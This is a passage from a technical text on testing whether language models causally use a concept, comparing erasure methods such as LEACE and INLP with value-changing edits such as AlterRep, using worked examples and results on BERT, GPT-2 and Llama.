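Suppose first that performance drops more than in the controls. The later layers are the same with and without the edit, so the change in output must come from the difference between h and h′. For mean projection and LEACE, that difference lies entirely in the removed subspace. The result therefore shows that the output depends on something in that subspace, but the subspace may contain more than the concept. Elazar and colleagues give the example of a word's position in the sentence, which correlates with its grammatical role. An eraser for grammatical role may also remove some information about position.

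If the drop is no larger than with random removal, the experiment provides no evidence that the network uses the concept. It also provides no evidence against use, because general damage may hide a real effect.

If performance does not drop, the network can do this task on these inputs without whatever the edit removed at that point. The table lists the main rival explanations for each outcome.

| Outcome | Rival explanation | Check |
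|---|---|---|
| Drop beyond controls | The eraser removed a correlated property | Refit it on balanced data or within each value of that property |
| Drop beyond controls | Later layers mishandle unfamiliar states | Compare erasers that remove the same linear information, and look for errors specific to the concept |
| Drop beyond controls | The edit was unusually large | Use control directions matched for edit size |
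| Drop beyond controls | One fit or one random draw was unrepresentative | Repeat both and measure on fresh data |
| Drop no larger than random | The eraser removed too many directions | Use an eraser of lower rank |
| Drop no larger than random | The control removed more than the eraser did | Match the rank actually lost |
| No drop | The concept is still readable at that layer | Refit linear and nonlinear probes |
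| No drop | Other tokens or later layers supply the concept | Erase at more tokens and layers, and probe the later layers |
| No drop | Accuracy is too coarse a measure | Compare the output probabilities |
| No drop | No edit of this kind would affect the task | Erase the task's own answer as a trial |

Balancing the data does not control for correlated properties that nobody has labelled. Comparing erasers can show that part of a drop in performance depends on where the edit moves the hidden states, but it cannot rule out that the rest does too.

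### Why no drop does not show non-use

Suppose a network stores the subject's grammatical number at two tokens, as n₁ and n₂. Each is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. The network adds them and chooses a plural verb if the total is positive and a singular verb if it is negative. The table shows what happens when the subject is plural.

| Edit | n₁ | n₂ | Total | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
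| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | Plural |
| Erase n₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Plural |
| Erase both | 0 | 0 | 0 | Guess |
| Reverse n₁ | −1 | 1 | 0 | Guess |
| Reverse n₁ and make it four times as large | −4 | 1 | −3 | Singular |

Erasing n₁ leaves accuracy unchanged, even though the network adds n₁ to the total in every sentence. The total falls from 2 to 1, so measuring the verb scores would reveal the effect. But if the network used n₂ only when n₁ was missing, erasing n₁ wouldn't change the output, and even the verb scores wouldn't reveal that the network uses n₁.

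To rule out such backups, the experimenter would have to remove every copy of the concept in every form that the later layers could use. No finite set of probes can establish that this has been done in a large network. If an erasure has no effect, that is therefore evidence only about one edit at one place. The effect can vary by layer even within a single network. Elazar and colleagues found that erasing information about where phrases end harmed BERT's prediction of hidden words most at layer 6 of 12.

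### What the network uses and what a new reader could recover

A test of whether a network uses a concept has to keep the later layers frozen, because retraining them produces a different network. Canby and colleagues argue that earlier studies showed the flaws of erasure only for models that could be fine-tuned afterwards, a setting that doesn't show what an existing model uses. This understates the earlier evidence, because Kumar and colleagues found serious damage in classifiers they had frozen.

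A refitted probe measures what information a newly trained model could recover, but the network's frozen layers may not use that information. Davies and Khakzar describe an argument that a probe should have the same architecture as the network, so that it better reflects the information the network can use. Such a probe still learns its own weights, so its success shows only that layers with that architecture could use the information.

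The gold-label control also relies on a retrained output layer. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that even if performance fully recovers, the edit may have removed unrelated information that the labels compensate for.

Retrained readers provide the relevant evidence when the goal is to stop other people from recovering a private attribute. For a causal claim about an existing network, the main evidence has to come from the frozen network's output, though retrained readers help interpret a null result.

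### AlterRep: changing a concept's value

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, introduced AlterRep, the counterfactual method that uses INLP's directions. Let each direction w have length 1, and let h_N be the part of the hidden state outside all of them. The edits towards the two values of the concept are

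h⁺ = h_N + α Σ |w·h| w

h⁻ = h_N − α Σ |w·h| w

where α sets the strength. All of INLP's probes then predict the chosen value.

For the earlier example h = (3, 1), the part along the direction (1, 1) is (2, 2) and the rest is (1, −1). With α = 1, h⁺ is (3, 1), the original state, and h⁻ is (−1, −3). With α = 4, the value used in the main experiment, h⁺ is (9, 7) and h⁻ is (−7, −9). A large α can move a state far from its original position, so AlterRep can also produce unfamiliar states.

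Ravfogel and colleagues used AlterRep to study *relative clauses*, which describe a noun. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the relative clause is *the officers love*. The blank is outside it, so the verb must agree with *skater*. If BERT uses clause boundaries correctly, an edit that marks the blank as inside the clause should make BERT favour *are*, and an edit that marks the blank as outside should make it favour *is*.

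They fitted INLP on generated sentences, chosen so that the same words appeared both inside and outside relative clauses. All the verbs were in the past tense, which made the eight directions less likely to also encode number agreement. They then edited the hidden state at the blank, one layer at a time. They measured error as the wrong verb's probability divided by the combined probability of *is* and *are*.

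Before any edit, the average error was 8% when the two nouns differed in number. Marking the blank as inside the clause raised it by up to 14 percentage points, at layer 7. Marking it as outside lowered it by at most 2 points, at layer 6, and the error bars overlapped. Among sentences where BERT had originally preferred the wrong verb, the error fell by up to 16 points. This drop is weaker evidence than it appears, because any edit that brought the two probabilities closer would lower the error in these sentences.

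The controls make the overall result more convincing. The error did not change significantly in sentences without relative clauses or in those where both nouns had the same grammatical number. Edits along ten random sets of directions did not produce the predicted pattern. Directions fitted to one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly.

Probes could decode the clause boundaries at every layer, but only edits to the middle layers changed agreement as predicted. Ravfogel and colleagues caution that a negative result does not prove a layer's information is unused, because later nonlinear layers may transform the edited state in ways the method does not capture.

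AlterRep's main advantage over erasure is that researchers can predict which way the model's output should change. General damage can lower accuracy, but it is less likely to make the verb agree with a particular wrong noun. In Canby and colleagues' tests on BERT's last layer, AlterRep was also far more complete than INLP, though slightly less selective. But it shares INLP's problem with correlated properties, because it changes everything stored along the same directions.

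### Changing a graded concept

Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, extended value changes to *verb bias*. This is a verb's degree of preference for one sentence structure over another, such as "gave her a book" over "gave a book to her". They extracted vectors from Llama-2-13B that, when added to its hidden states, made the model favour the structure of earlier sentences. They then fitted a direction for verb bias and moved each vector along it.

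Reversing the bias values reversed the relation between a verb's bias and the vector's effect on later sentences. Giving every verb the same extreme value largely removed it.

The vectors also encoded how unexpected an earlier sentence's structure was for its verb. Editing this information changed the model's preferences, but adding the unedited vectors did not produce the larger effects that unexpected sentences normally have. Zhou and colleagues conclude that this information was present in the vectors they added, but that the model did not causally use it. A network can therefore respond to edits to a variable even if it does not use that variable in the unedited computation.

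### Guerner and colleagues' four conditions

Guerner and colleagues define the conditions a subspace should meet if it contains a concept and nothing else. They split each hidden state into h∥, the part inside the subspace, and h⊥, the rest. As described earlier, they then combine h∥ and h⊥ from independently chosen contexts to break the correlation between them. Let X be the next word and C its value for the concept, such as singular or plural. They calculate all the information quantities from the language model's own predictions, without training a probe.

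The table gives their scores for one-dimensional subspaces that LEACE found. The ideal score is 100%. Scores can exceed this because each score is the information in the recombined states divided by the information in the ordinary ones.

| Condition | What it requires | GPT-2 Large, English number | Llama 2, English number | French GPT-2, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | h⊥ has no information about C | 78% | 76% | 57% |
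| Encapsulation | h∥ has all the information about C | 52% | 55% | 34% |
| Containment | Given C, h∥ adds nothing about X | 87% | 78% | 93% |
| Stability | Given C, h⊥ has all the information about X | 100% | 105% | 95% |

Judged by stability alone, the English subspaces would look nearly ideal, but they contained only about half of the information about number.

The same split provides a way to change the concept. To set C to plural, Guerner and colleagues keep h⊥ from the current context and replace h∥ with the corresponding part from contexts that call for a plural verb. They average the predictions over many such replacements:

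p(x | h⊥, do(C = c)) = average over g of p(x | h⊥ + g∥)

Here g is a hidden state from a context with value c, and *do* marks a value that the experimenter sets.

For English number, both models then preferred the chosen verb form almost as often as the unedited models preferred the correct one. The method failed for French gender, where accuracy was lower than after erasure. Guerner and colleagues attribute this failure to the French model, which was smaller than GPT-2 Large and had less training data.

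The causal interpretation depends on strong assumptions. It treats the two parts of the hidden state as independent, an assumption that Guerner and colleagues say probably never holds in practice. It also assumes that the model selects a value of C before choosing the word, and that this value helps determine the hidden state, whereas an ordinary language model computes the hidden state from the context alone. Finding the subspace that best meets the conditions required too much computation, so the results describe the subspaces that LEACE found, which may not be the best ones.

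In a further test, Guerner and colleagues compared erasing a concept with changing its value, using the same projection for both. Their data came from CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews that includes versions people rewrote to change the opinion of one aspect, such as the food. In classifiers that predict a review's star rating, they measured how far the effect of editing a hidden state differed in direction from the effect of rewriting the text, where 0 means the same direction. Replacing LEACE's erasure with a value change lowered this error from 0.77 to 0.58 in BERT and from 0.83 to 0.59 in RoBERTa, but barely changed it in GPT-2, from 1.00 to 0.99.

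When a concept has a natural alternative value, there is good reason to change the value rather than erase the concept, because text rewritten with the other value provides a reference for the edit. Erasing grammatical number has no such reference.

### What erasure still does better

Erasure tests whether the network needs the information at a particular point. In the example with two copies of the subject's number, the strongest reversal of n₁ makes the network select the wrong verb, but erasing n₁ does not. So n₁ can influence the selection, but the network can select correctly without it. Running both edits on the same subspace would distinguish influence from necessity.

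Erasure also needs only labeled inputs. Activation patching, as Barez and colleagues describe it, needs one input with the property and another without it. Canby and colleagues note that some related methods require pairs of inputs that are identical except for the property. Such pairs are easy to make for grammatical number (*boy* and *boys*) but much harder for part of speech. AlterRep does not need pairs either, but it does not test necessity.

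Changing a value also requires the experimenter to choose a new one. With 12 parts of speech, a noun could become a verb, a determiner or any of nine others, and each choice might have a different effect. Erasure removes the linear distinctions among all 12 at once.

### A template for a bounded claim

A claim about causal use should state the conditions under which the experimenter found the effect. The table gives a template for such a claim, filled in with one result from Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, who used LEACE to erase part of speech from BERT.

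| Item | Part of speech in BERT |
|---|---|
| Layer | Last hidden state, before the word-prediction component |
| Tokens | The position of the hidden word |
| Data | English Universal Dependencies text, with 39,832 training and 1,700 test sentences |
| Labels | 12 coarse parts of speech |
| Reader class | BERT's frozen word-prediction component for the effect, and a linear probe for completeness |
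| Completeness | The probe scored below the 31.8% that guessing the most common label would achieve |
| Controls | Removal of 12 random directions, and restoration of the correct labels |
| Effect size | Accuracy fell from 57.0% to 50.4%, compared with 56.7% after random removal |

These entries support the claim that when BERT predicts masked words in this text, its word-prediction component depends on something in the last hidden state that LEACE removes when fitted to coarse part of speech. Removing it lowers accuracy by 6.5 percentage points, while removing random directions lowers accuracy by 0.2 points.

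The test set contains 47,095 tokens, so the sampling error on each accuracy is only about 0.2 percentage points if we treat the tokens as independent. But that estimate leaves out variation between runs, and Barez and colleagues recommend checking that probing results hold across random seeds and data splits.

The claim refers only to "something" because the controls do not separate the effect of removing part of speech from the effect of removing properties that correlate with it, or from the effect of an unfamiliar hidden state. The larger drop after mean projection (to 48.6%) shows that part of the damage can depend on where an edit moves the state.

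The pattern of errors supports a more specific interpretation. After LEACE, accuracy fell by 68 points on determiners and 60 on conjunctions, but did not fall on nouns or verbs. These percentages could come from as few as 34 determiners and five conjunctions, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain.

Elazar and colleagues found a similar pattern with INLP when they erased one distinction at a time. Erasing the distinction between determiners and all other words lowered accuracy by 5.9 points, compared with 1.2 points for nouns. Removing random directions lowered it by at most 0.9 points. A claim about determiners would therefore have better support than one about every part of speech. To attribute the effect to the determiner label itself, an experimenter would still need to refit the eraser while holding correlated properties, such as word frequency and position, constant.
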